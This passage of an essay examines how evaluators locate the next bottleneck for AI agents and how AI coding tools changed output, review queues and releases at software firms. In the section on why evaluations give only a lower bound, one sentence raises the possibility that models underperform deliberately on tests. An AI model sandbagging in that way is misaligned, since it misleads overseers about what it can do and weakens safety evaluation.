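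But an agent in the real world may try many times, and then its chance of success depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose an agent must pass four milestones, has a 5 percent chance of passing one on each try, and can make 20 tries in total. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs any four successes, and it completes the task 1.6 percent of the time. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and it completes the task about 0.01 percent of the time.

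Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to the forty failures on "Implement paper". They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

These calculations assume that an agent's success at one milestone is independent of its success at the next. Suppose instead that a hidden factor makes every attempt succeed in 10 percent of campaigns and every attempt fail in the rest. Evaluators who test two milestones separately in fresh runs will then measure a 10 percent success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives 1 percent for the pair, but the agent will complete both 10 percent of the time. Højmark and colleagues (2024), whom Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite, found that estimates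 from milestones can be too low.

Estimates from tests that start an agent partway through a task can also be too high, because evaluators usually prepare a clean starting point. An agent that reached the third milestone by itself may have many of its own mistakes in its log, and Sinha and colleagues found that such a history makes some models less accurate.

#### Testing skills on their own

Developers can also test small skills outside any larger task. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 short tasks, typically requiring two steps for a person, that cover 97 kinds of on-screen control, such as date pickers and sliders. The agents tested averaged below 60 percent success on each of several controls that involve dragging, including sliders and reorderable lists. In a long office task, developers might mistake an agent's failure to use a slider for an inability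 to plan.

Scores for broader skills are a poorer guide. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 15 models' benchmark scores for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge to predict how well each model would handle customer requests at a simulated bank. The predictions were off by 6.9 points on average, compared with 8.5 points for guessing the average score of the other models, so the benchmarks helped only a little.

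Recovering from errors was among the hardest abilities to predict. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 had close scores on the knowledge benchmark (88 and 92) but very different scores on recovery (38 and 69). Guo and colleagues could score recovery only in runs where the agent had made an error and had a chance to correct it. As agents make fewer errors, evaluators will need more runs to measure recovery.

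### Counting how much help the agent needs

Phuong and colleagues also measured how much information a human expert had to supply for the agent to succeed. They counted it in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. An expert who picks the best of eight actions the agent proposes supplies three bits, because 2³ is 8.

Suppose an agent gets stuck three times during a job, and each time the expert picks one of eight proposed actions. That is three bits of help each time, or nine in total. An agent choosing at random from the same proposals would pick correctly all three times in about one of every 512 tries. Another agent might need 90 bits. Both would probably fail all of 100 unaided runs, but the first is much closer to doing the job.

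An ordinary evaluation run usually stops at the first serious obstacle. If an expert helps the agent past each obstacle, a single run can test every step of the task. Evaluators need to record where the agent needed help in order to find the next bottleneck. That record lists the agent's weak points in the order they came up.

The main danger is that a hint helps with more than the obstacle it was meant for. If an expert tells an agent repairing a program that the date function mishandles leap years, the hint reveals the file, the cause and most of the correction. The agent's success is then only weak evidence that it could have found the cause itself with a working search tool. Evaluators can reduce this problem by writing a series of hints before the runs begin and giving the least informative one first.

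*The Agent's First Day* (2026) uses graded hints of this kind on difficult simulated office tasks. Hints about how to approach each task raised the average score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 0.24 to 0.83. Learning from its own repeated attempts added only 0.04. So planning seems to have been the bottleneck, with the next limit much higher. But the hints came from people who knew what a good approach looked like. A model somewhat better at planning would still produce worse plans than theirs, and might gain much less.

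*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a related measure, the amount of user involvement an agent requests to finish a task. The evaluators first run the agent without assistance, then let a person or another AI help and keep a log. This suits agents that can detect when they are stuck. An agent that does not detect its own mistake will not ask for help with it, so the helper also has to watch for errors.

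### Replacing one part with correct output

When a system consists of separate parts that pass their results along, developers can replace one part's output with the correct output and then run the rest of the system. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues did this with a program that wrote captions for photographs in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017).

The program had three parts. A detector listed words for what was in the photograph, from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model, much simpler than today's, turned those words into 500 likely sentences without seeing the photograph. A ranker then compared the sentences with the photograph and chose one.

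Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to rate a captioning program's captions for 1,000 photographs and then to repair the output of each part of the program. The workers corrected the detector's list of objects and activities, removed sentences that were nonsensical or badly written, and picked the best of the ranker's top ten captions. After each repair, the rest of the program ran as usual and workers rated the new captions.

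| What the workers repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

The program's designers expected the detector to matter most, but repairing the ranker helped more. They learned this without building a better ranker, and the most expensive version of the experiment cost $1,850.

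Correcting the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions by 0.7 points. The drop could easily be chance, but individual photographs show how a repair can do harm. In one, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse. The detector's mistake had hidden a weakness in the language model, which gave such a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses that it wrote about a person instead.

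Such interactions hardly show in the averages. Repairing the three parts separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, and repairing everything together gained 29.1, so tests of each part alone could have predicted the combined result quite well. This may be partly luck, because two opposite effects offset each other. Some photographs needed two repairs at once, which makes the combined gain larger than the sum, while others could be fixed by either of two repairs, which makes it smaller.

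The experiment also revealed limits that would remain after other parts were improved. For 19 percent of the photographs, most workers found no good caption among the ranker's top ten, so even perfect choices from that list could not have helped. After all the repairs, 13 percent of captions were still unsatisfactory. One photograph showed a guitar, but the program's vocabulary did not include that word. The designers could know before improving any of the three parts that expanding the vocabulary would be a sensible project after those repairs.

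The method works only for parts whose output people can read and correct. It also simulates a perfect part, which developers can rarely build. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the workers' corrections, to imitate a part that has improved but still makes mistakes.

An agent built on one language model has no separate planner or ranker to replace, but researchers can stop it, correct something it wrote and let it continue. Guo and colleagues tried this in the simulated bank. They restarted earlier runs from saved points, corrected or damaged one piece of content, and compared the results with those of unedited runs. The average score did not change in most groups of cases, though each group included fewer than five tasks. Correcting the name of a tool led to success once, but not when they repeated the experiment. In another case they corrected the agent's written plan but,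 following their protocol, did not change its next action, so the test could not show what a better plan would have led to.

When correcting one part has no effect, developers cannot tell whether that part was already fine or a second weakness kept the correction from helping. To find out, they have to correct the second weakness too.

### Removing several limits at once

Ecologists look for the next bottleneck with a standard experiment that has a factorial design, meaning it tries every combination of treatments. Plants and algae need both nitrogen and phosphorus, so researchers add nitrogen to one group of plots or water samples, phosphorus to a second, both to a third and nothing to a fourth.

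Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, sorted 641 of these experiments by how the amount of plant or algal growth responded:

| Response | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Grew more only with both nutrients | 114 |
| Grew more with either nutrient alone | 65 |
| Grew more with one alone, and further with both | 141 |
| Responded to only one nutrient | 95 |
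| Some negative response | 95 |
| No response | 131 |

In the 141 experiments in the third row, the second nutrient had no effect by itself but increased growth once the first was plentiful. Harpole and colleagues call this serial limitation, and it is an ecological example of a masked bottleneck. In the 114 experiments in the first row, neither nutrient alone had a noticeable effect, as when the workshop's saw and drill can each handle only 10 brackets a day. Together, these two rows make up 40 percent of the experiments.

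The split between the two rows is less certain. Harpole and colleagues counted a response only if growth was at least 38.5 percent above the untreated group. With a higher threshold, more experiments seemed to show a response only when both nutrients were added together, because small responses to one nutrient no longer counted.

In 59 experiments, adding one of two nutrients reduced growth, and adding both reversed the loss. Some of these results are probably sampling error. But they are a reason not to discard a fix just because it does harm by itself, since the harm may occur only because a second fix is missing.

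A limit can also be masked by more than one other limit. Browning and Moore (2023), in *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation*, found 24 experiments in which researchers had added cobalt alone to seawater. Cobalt was not the primary limit in any of them. But in part of the southeast Atlantic, cobalt often increased growth after researchers had added both nitrogen and iron.

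Browning and Moore also checked whether the nutrients already in the water could predict the result. The scarcest nutrient, relative to what algae need, was the limiting one in 74 percent of cases. In another 16 percent, two nutrients limited growth together, which Browning and Moore describe as hard to predict from concentrations alone. Measuring concentrations therefore usually identified the limiting nutrient, but was less reliable for predicting whether adding more of it would be enough.

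#### A worked example

Suppose developers have an agent that repairs faulty programs, and they suspect two limits. It may have trouble finding the right file (A), and it may lack a good way to test its corrections (B). They can help with A by naming the file and with B by supplying a working test program. They run the agent in all four conditions:

| | No help with B | Help with B |
|---|---|---|
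| No help with A | 5% | 5% |
| Help with A | 8% | 60% |

If they had tested A alone, they would have seen a gain of three points and perhaps decided that a better search tool was not worth building. They would have dropped B, which produces no gain by itself. With both kinds of help, the actual success rate is 60 percent, but adding the separate gains predicts only 8 percent. Multiplying them gives the same prediction, since A raises success by a factor of 1.6 and B by a factor of 1.

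The difference is the interaction, which is the combined result minus what the separate results would predict:

60 − 8 − 5 + 5 = 52 percentage points

One explanation is that the tasks differ in what they require. If help never hurts and the agent always gets the same result on a given task, then 5 percent of tasks need no help, 3 percent need only the file, and 52 percent need both the file and the test program. The other 40 percent need something the developers did not supply.

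B is a masked bottleneck here. Supplying the test program adds nothing until the agent has the right file, but then adds 52 percentage points. A was binding, but removing it alone helped only slightly, so it would be easy to miss as well. By the usual standards, the developers would need about 1,060 runs in each condition to detect a rise from 5 to 8 percent, but only about a dozen to detect a rise from 5 to 60 percent. Testing both changes together therefore takes far fewer runs than testing each alone thoroughly, and is more informative.

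However, the number of combinations doubles with each suspected limit, so ten limits give 1,024. A plan that needs fewer conditions is to give all ten kinds of help at once and, if the agent succeeds, take away each one in turn while keeping the other nine. That takes 12 conditions, including one with no help. In the example, taking away the file lowers success from 60 to 5 percent and taking away the test program lowers it to 8 percent, so both were necessary. This plan fails when two kinds of help can replace each other, because taking away either one then changes nothing.

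A factorial test can find only the limits that its designers thought to include. *Anaemic Streams* (2026) reports experiments in 40 streams in which researchers added iron and other metals as well as nitrogen and phosphorus. Iron, alone or with other nutrients, limited growth in 21 streams, which is within one of the number for phosphorus. An experiment with only the two usual nutrients, nitrogen and phosphorus, would have missed iron's effect. In the program-repairing example, the 40 percent of tasks that still fail are a sign that the list of tested limits is incomplete.

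### Getting more out of the model

Better elicitation can remove limits that developers have not precisely identified. If it raises performance a lot, the earlier evaluation had a large elicitation gap.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite results for a benchmark of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. The same model's success rate ranged from about 20 to 80 percent depending on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini completed 83.1 percent of tasks when it had a text description of everything on the page, but 48.9 percent when it had only a screenshot and had to click by coordinates.

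Extra help can lower a model's score. GPT-5.4 completed 83.8 percent of the same tasks from plain screenshots, but 77.0 percent when the screenshots had numbered labels and it chose targets by number. A developer who tested it only with labels would have underestimated what it could do.

Repeated attempts at each task can help distinguish bad luck from inability. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5 percent of runs. If it has a 5 percent chance on every task, ten attempts at each will solve about 40 percent of them at least once. If it always solves the same 5 percent of tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 5 percent. A reliable way of recognising good attempts could raise the success rate from 5 to about 40 percent in the first case, but it wouldn't help in the second, where the agent lacks something that more attempts can't provide.

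The results of further training are harder to interpret because training may teach the model a new ability instead of bringing out an existing one. This distinction matters little to a developer who plans to train the model anyway, but more to someone asking what the current model could do for a user with better instructions.

#### Why an evaluation gives a lower bound

A model's success shows that it can do the task under at least one set of conditions. Its failure shows only that it did not succeed under the conditions tested. Let s(e) be the model's true success rate when testers use method e. The most it can do is the highest value of s(e) over every possible method, and testers try only some of them:

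highest s(e) among methods tried ≤ highest s(e) among all methods

This holds for true success rates, but measured scores also depend on luck. If testers try 20 prompts on 100 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50 percent, the highest score will be about 59 percent. Testers should retest the top-scoring prompt on new tasks. A score can also be too high if the model saw the answers in training.

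A system's test result may be a lower bound on what the system can do, but the model inside it may be able to do less. Riegler and colleagues built a fault-finding program around a very small language model, and it found all nine faults they had planted in a piece of test software. When they removed the hand-written parts of the program, the model found none that they could confirm by making the software crash, though it named the correct line for two. Most of the ability came from the program around the model, so a better model might have changed little.

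Evaluators may also stop testing before they find the next bottleneck. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that someone who wants to misuse a model may put in much more effort than the people who tested it. Models may also underperform deliberately, which would make tests understate their abilities even more.

Published research often tests models that are weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.5 points behind, which is more than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

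Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. But papers often left out the settings too. Only 21 percent of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on. They also cite 2024 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which better elicitation made more difference on some agent tasks than moving to another version of the model.

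Someone who searches this literature for the next bottleneck may therefore find a limit that newer models have already passed, or that better settings would have removed. More than half of the abstracts in the audit stated conclusions about "AI" in general, which makes it easier to mistake such a limit for the next bottleneck.

### What benchmarks leave out

Some weaknesses stay hidden because benchmarks don't measure the relevant ability. Programming benchmarks, for example, have usually run automated tests on the code a model writes. The maintainers who decide which changes go into a software project also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and avoids unnecessary changes. These qualities make no difference while the code fails its tests, because maintainers would reject it anyway.

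SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of this type, tests whether models can fix real software bugs. By early 2026 the leading models were scoring around 80 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions, so the scores could be too high or too low.

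Even accurate scores would not show how many of the passing changes a maintainer would accept. To measure that, researchers would have to run the tests on one set of changes and then ask maintainers which of the passing ones they would accept.

A success rate also leaves out speed. In *ComponentBench*, even the fastest combination of model and interface took 3.7 times as long as a person on the same tasks. Speed makes no difference while an agent fails at a task, but it can limit how much work the agent gets done once the agent succeeds.

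In research work, benchmarks can hide a model's poor judgement about what is important. A typical benchmark supplies the question and specifies what counts as an answer, so a model can score well without choosing which result matters. Poor judgement makes little difference while the model cannot do the analysis at all, but it matters once the model can produce twenty correct charts and somebody has to decide which two belong in the report.

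### When it is possible to look ahead

Evaluations are best at finding the next bottleneck in advance when a task has separable steps and evaluators can supply the kind of help that a real improvement would bring. The captioning program was close to ideal because each part had a clear job, people could see what it should have produced, and the rest of the program used the corrected output exactly as it would have used output from a better part. Testing an agent with the right file already open is nearly as good, provided that a better search tool would leave the agent in much the same position.

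The next bottleneck is harder to find when the parts interact. Evaluators can still learn a lot from a factorial test, but only about the combinations they try. Ordinary records cannot show what the untested combinations would do, since Tsiatis's theorem shows that such records cannot even establish whether two causes of failure are related. Old results also may not carry over to a new model. One message helped Gemini 2.5 Flash find information but made Gemini 3.7 Flash worse at it.

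A created bottleneck is harder to anticipate because it does not exist until the fix is made. The workshop's owner could have measured her drill's capacity at any time, but she had to cut some wood with the new saw to learn that it left rough edges. Developers can sometimes detect such a bottleneck in advance with a small trial. They might connect an early version of a new search tool to the agent and check whether it returns so much text that the agent starts to make mistakes.

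Bottlenecks are hardest to find in advance when they appear in situations that no model has yet reached. To test an agent on the tenth month of a research project, evaluators would need nine months of notes, failed experiments and half-finished programs. They could invent this material or borrow a human team's records, but an agent might have kept different notes and made different mistakes, and nobody knows which differences matter. They could also wait for an agent to get that far by itself, but the earlier limits would be gone by then, so the test would come too late to find the next bottleneck in advance.

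## What happened in software firms that adopted AI coding tools

Companies that adopted AI coding tools wrote code much faster, but the other steps of their work changed far less. These companies automatically record nearly every step. Economists have used the records to follow the extra code on its way to users and found that most of the gain is lost before the code reaches them.

### From lines of code to releases

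A developer writes lines of code in files and saves each bundle of related changes as a commit. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request to ask other developers to review the changes before anyone adds them to the main version. Each project has its own repository, and its developers occasionally publish a numbered version, called a release, for users.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues measured how each of these quantities changed when developers adopted AI tools. They studied more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and combined its public records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used GitHub Copilot. Copilot began in 2022 as autocomplete, which suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches, followed in early 2025. Autonomous agents, which work on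 a task alone and then submit a pull request, arrived in May 2025.

Developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, so a simple comparison with non-adopters would exaggerate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been similarly active in the 12 weeks before. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in the same year could have been using AI without leaving a public trace. The main results compare output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with output in the 11 weeks before it. In those 11 weeks, the two groups followed almost the same trend.

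Adopters, unlike their partners, might still have been about to start a busy period. As a placebo test, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. In the first week, commits jumped by 137 percent for GitHub Pro and 413 percent for Docker. By weeks 21 to 30, the increases had shrunk to 14 percent for GitHub Pro, which they treat as no effect, and 23 percent for Docker.

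Interactive agents raised commits by 109 percent over the same period, far more than either placebo. The increase with autocomplete was only 36 percent, so a burst of activity could explain a fair part of it. But field experiments, which such bursts don't distort, had found a gain of about 26 percent from autocomplete, so much of its effect is probably real.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
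|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
| Files | 50.8% | 187.0% | 52.4% | 290.2% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Projects | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | – | 30.5% |

The paper's headline figures, 180 percent for commits, 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases, are rounded versions of the sums in the last column. The autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody observed a 180 percent rise in commits in any single group of developers. If the 2025 group already used autocomplete, the gains should be compounded rather than added, which gives about 230 percent for commits.

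The comparison between commits and releases is also imperfect. Autonomous agents cannot publish releases, so they add only to the sum for commits. Without them, the figures are 145 percent for commits and 30 percent for releases. The analysis of releases also included only developers who had published one in the 11 weeks before adoption, and only about 12 percent of those who adopted the agents had done so.

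These percentages are average gains per developer, not gains in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 percent, but together they produce only 11 percent more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter. Weighting each group's gain by its usual number of commits gives an overall gain of about 70 percent instead of 109 percent.

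The main pattern still appears in every column. If agents write wordier code, that could well inflate the first two rows, but it would not explain why commits rose by 109 percent and releases by 20 percent. The average commit did not shrink, so the difference does not come from developers splitting the same work into smaller commits.

The gain in releases is the least certain number in the table. It was 29 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but close to zero for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. The people who chose Claude Code may already have been more skilled, so the difference doesn't show that it is the better tool.

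### The estimate of 0.25

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They put the 228 percent increase in lines of code into the layered production formula and found that an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the output of the stage below best reproduced the gains at the five later stages. The remaining weight of 0.25 is on human effort.

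| | Measured gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

With these values, a tool that only writes code could raise releases by at most 9.5 percent, even if it supplied unlimited code. Autocomplete would already have achieved nearly all of that gain.

That conclusion depends heavily on the first number, the 228 percent increase in code. Demirer and colleagues argue that autocomplete does not pad code, since the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion, but she may still accept something longer than she would have typed. If the useful increase was only 100 percent, an elasticity of 1, with a weight of about 0.62, would fit the later stages slightly better than 0.25 does, and an elasticity of 1 puts no ceiling on releases. Demirer and colleagues call their formula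 highly stylised and the result suggestive, which seems right. The measurements show that gains shrink at later stages, but they don't establish how strict the limit is.

The formula also fails for agents, probably because they help with later steps as well as writing code. If it assumes that agents only write code, it predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than interactive agents produced. For autonomous agents, its prediction is close to the measured gain in commits but far too low for pull requests. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by twice as much as commits, and opening pull requests is part of their job.

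### More apps, but not more use

Released software still needs users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores. For three of those stores, they also measured how much people used each month's new apps in the apps' first three months.

Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, though growth had begun before agents were available. The number of new apps a month on Google's Play Store had been falling for years, reaching 42,000 in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, hardly changed.

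Total use of the new apps did not rise in any of the three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people were finding niche apps that suited them better. But apps with at least ten ratings went from about 21 percent of 40,000 (8,400) to 14 percent of 100,000 (14,000), so the number of apps with a modest audience may well have increased.

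The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention for apps than before. In the second case, the limit is demand, just as the bracket workshop would be limited by its number of customers if all its machines were fast. It may also be that users have not found the new apps yet, since the data cover little more than a year of agent use.

### Inside companies

Public projects on GitHub provide little information about software that companies write for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on companies from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover code, calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list pieces of work, called issues. A team marks an issue as resolved once the work is in use.

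Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change at each company after it adopted them with the change over the same months at companies that had not yet adopted them. This works if both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. In support of that assumption, they point out that security checks, legal approval and trials take much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The comparison would mislead if companies often adopted AI as part of a wider reorganisation.

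The results have changed as the data have grown. According to Jellyfish, a preliminary version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and found no significant increase in features shipped. Chris Woodruff, who writes about software design, describes the version of 14 November in Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. These are the effects of adopting agents in the two later versions:

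| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Engineers | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

The November version covers a different set of companies and adds five months of data, during which agents improved. Any of these differences could have affected the estimates. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in output of more than 12 percent. The November estimate for resolved issues is slightly above that limit, so the finding has changed from no detectable gain to a probable but modest gain.

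Counting issues would understate the gain if issues had become bigger pieces of work. Chen and Stratton checked this in August by predicting how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted time did not change.

These increases are much smaller than the ones on GitHub, partly because a company counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers never use the tool. But a similar share of the increase is lost at later stages of the work. The increase in resolved issues was 38 percent as large as the increase in pull requests. For interactive agents on GitHub, the corresponding figure for releases was 31 percent.

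The values fitted to autocomplete also match the company data surprisingly well. If a resolved issue is two stages beyond a pull request, as a release is, these values imply that a 35.7 percent gain in pull requests produces a 14.7 percent gain in resolved issues, close to the estimated 13.7 percent. But an elasticity of 1 with the weight of 0.62 gives 12.5 percent, which is nearly as close, and the estimate is borderline, compatible with anything from about zero to 27 percent. So we can't determine the elasticity from the company data either.

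### Longer queues and more reviewers

Much of the extra code had to wait for review. According to Woodruff's account of the November version, the time from opening a pull request to approval rose by 56.1 percent. Pull requests waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5 percent longer once started. Reviewers also left 38.6 percent more comments on each change.

Companies responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. If all the additional review labour came from coding, engineers went from spending almost twice as much effort on coding as on review to spending about the same on each. Demirer and colleagues left this kind of adjustment out of their model. It should make the loss along the chain smaller than in a company that kept everyone in place.

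Moving people has limits, though, because someone already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of reviews, and a new employee cannot gain that familiarity in the first week. Although 79.1 percent of the companies used AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can help with slow manual steps as long as they do not depend on technical or institutional knowledge, but code review depends on both.

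The estimated change in bug reports per developer was slightly negative but not significant. The day before reading the study, Woodruff had written that most teams were approving AI code with hardly a glance. He withdrew that claim after seeing the results, and now thinks reviewers are catching the extra bugs and sending the code back. That fits the longer reviews and additional comments, but the same results would appear if the code had no more bugs than before and reviewers were just being cautious.

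Bug reports are also a limited measure of quality because they don't show how serious a fault is. The study has no data on outages, but in one of 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code. Companies that pay to have their engineering measured may be more careful than most. Less reassuringly, a 2025 study cited in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) linked AI use to higher throughput but less stable delivery. That study was by DORA, a research programme on software delivery.

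### Whether review was a masked bottleneck

The evidence that review became a bottleneck is that work piled up in front of it, as the undrilled brackets did in front of the drill. A small gain in finished work is not enough to show this, because coding is only part of software work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35 percent of the total. If that part became 1.357 times as fast, in line with the rise in pull requests, Amdahl's law predicts an overall gain of 7 to 10 percent even with no queue. The measured gain in resolved issues was no smaller than that.

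Even before a company bought any AI, only so many of its people understood a given piece of code and could review it, just as the drill could handle only 14 brackets a day before the new saw. The earlier AI assistants did little to expose this limit. The August version estimates that they raised pull requests by only 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Review could therefore have been mostly a masked bottleneck for a company that adopted agents in early 2025.

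By the end of 2025, code review was a known bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports 2025 figures from Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering data, on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, but reviews took 91 percent longer. The average pull request was 154 percent larger, and bugs rose by 9 percent. A manager who bought agents in 2026 could have used these figures to plan for more reviewers.

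Larger pull requests suggest that AI tools created part of the review bottleneck rather than only revealing it, because reviewers have more to read in each one. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how this can happen in a team whose AI-written code looks fine at first. Defects appear later, requests for fixes get larger, and senior engineers spend more of their time reading and repairing code.

A simple model of a queue helps to separate the volume of code from the effort each change requires. If changes arrive at random, and reviewers could handle c a day while a arrive, the average time from submission to approval is

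1 / (c − a) days

The higher volume of changes could by itself explain the whole increase in approval time. Suppose reviewers could handle 20 changes a day and 10 arrived, so that approval took 1/(20 − 10), or 0.1 days. With 35.7 percent more arrivals, or 13.57 a day, approval would take 1/(20 − 13.57), or 0.156 days. That is 56 percent longer, the same as the measured increase, but the match depends on assuming that reviewers were initially busy half the time.

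But the companies also put 43.4 percent more labour into review. In the example, this raises capacity to 28.7 changes a day and should cut the time to approval to 0.066 days, well below where it started. Approval became slower instead, so each change must have taken more work to review, about 44 percent more in the example. If the reviewers had been busier at the start, this increase would be smaller, but never below 6 percent, because review labour grew by that much more than pull requests did.

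If the estimate of review labour is right, adopting AI probably created some of the bottleneck rather than just revealing it. The estimate comes from Chen and Stratton's model of how companies work, not from timesheets. They attribute the extra effort to lower quality, and a larger share of changes did need revision. But reviewers may also have been stricter because they distrusted AI, or the engineers who moved to review may have known the code less well. A company could test these explanations by timing reviews of code that people wrote without AI. If those reviews take as long as they did before adoption, the extra effort comes from the AI-written code.

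### What engineers report

Logs record how long a reviewer took, but finding out whether she understood what she approved requires asking her. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Of the respondents, 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as those written by people, and 14 percent said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI code and applied them consistently.

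In the same survey, 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. This is consistent with the queues in the company data, but CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Half of respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI tools, which is in line with Chen and Stratton's estimate.

The survey also found that 47 percent of respondents worked at organisations that rely on AI agents to review code the agents wrote. Chen and Stratton found that people still did most of the reviewing. Both findings can be true, since a company may use an agent for the first check and a person for the final approval. However, a company that skips human approval will have short review queues, and no one will be able to tell the reason from its approval times.

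Neither of the large studies covers all the firms that adopted AI coding tools. Demirer and colleagues could see only public projects. They checked their coverage against GitHub's internal data for November 2025 and found that public traces identified 24.2 percent of the people who used autonomous agents. Those people did 72.9 percent of their agent work in public, but the other three quarters of users may work quite differently. Chen and Stratton could see private code, but only at companies that buy Jellyfish's product.

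### Five years ahead

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. According to Woodruff, if coding keeps getting faster while review stays at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031, or about 10 percent a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent, or about 35 percent a year.

The gap between the two is the model's estimate of how much easing this one constraint would raise output. It is less useful as a forecast of what better review tools would bring, because output can rise by 341 percent only if nothing after review becomes the next limit. User demand may be that next limit, since the supply of new apps in the app stores has already grown a good deal but their total use has not.

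Woodruff worries about how managers will react to the larger number. They can speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that make code easier to understand. They can also let a second model approve the first one's work, or set a target for approval times. Both kinds of response reduce time to approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a related target at a software company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. An engineer can help meet such a goal by writing more good code, splitting the same work into smaller pieces, or approving colleagues' changes without reading them closely.

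## What masked bottlenecks mean for forecasts of AI progress

Chen and Stratton's two simulations of software output could mislead in opposite directions if read as forecasts. The lower figure would be too low if code review, a known limit, stopped holding output back, and the higher one would be too high if the trend it extends ran into another limit.

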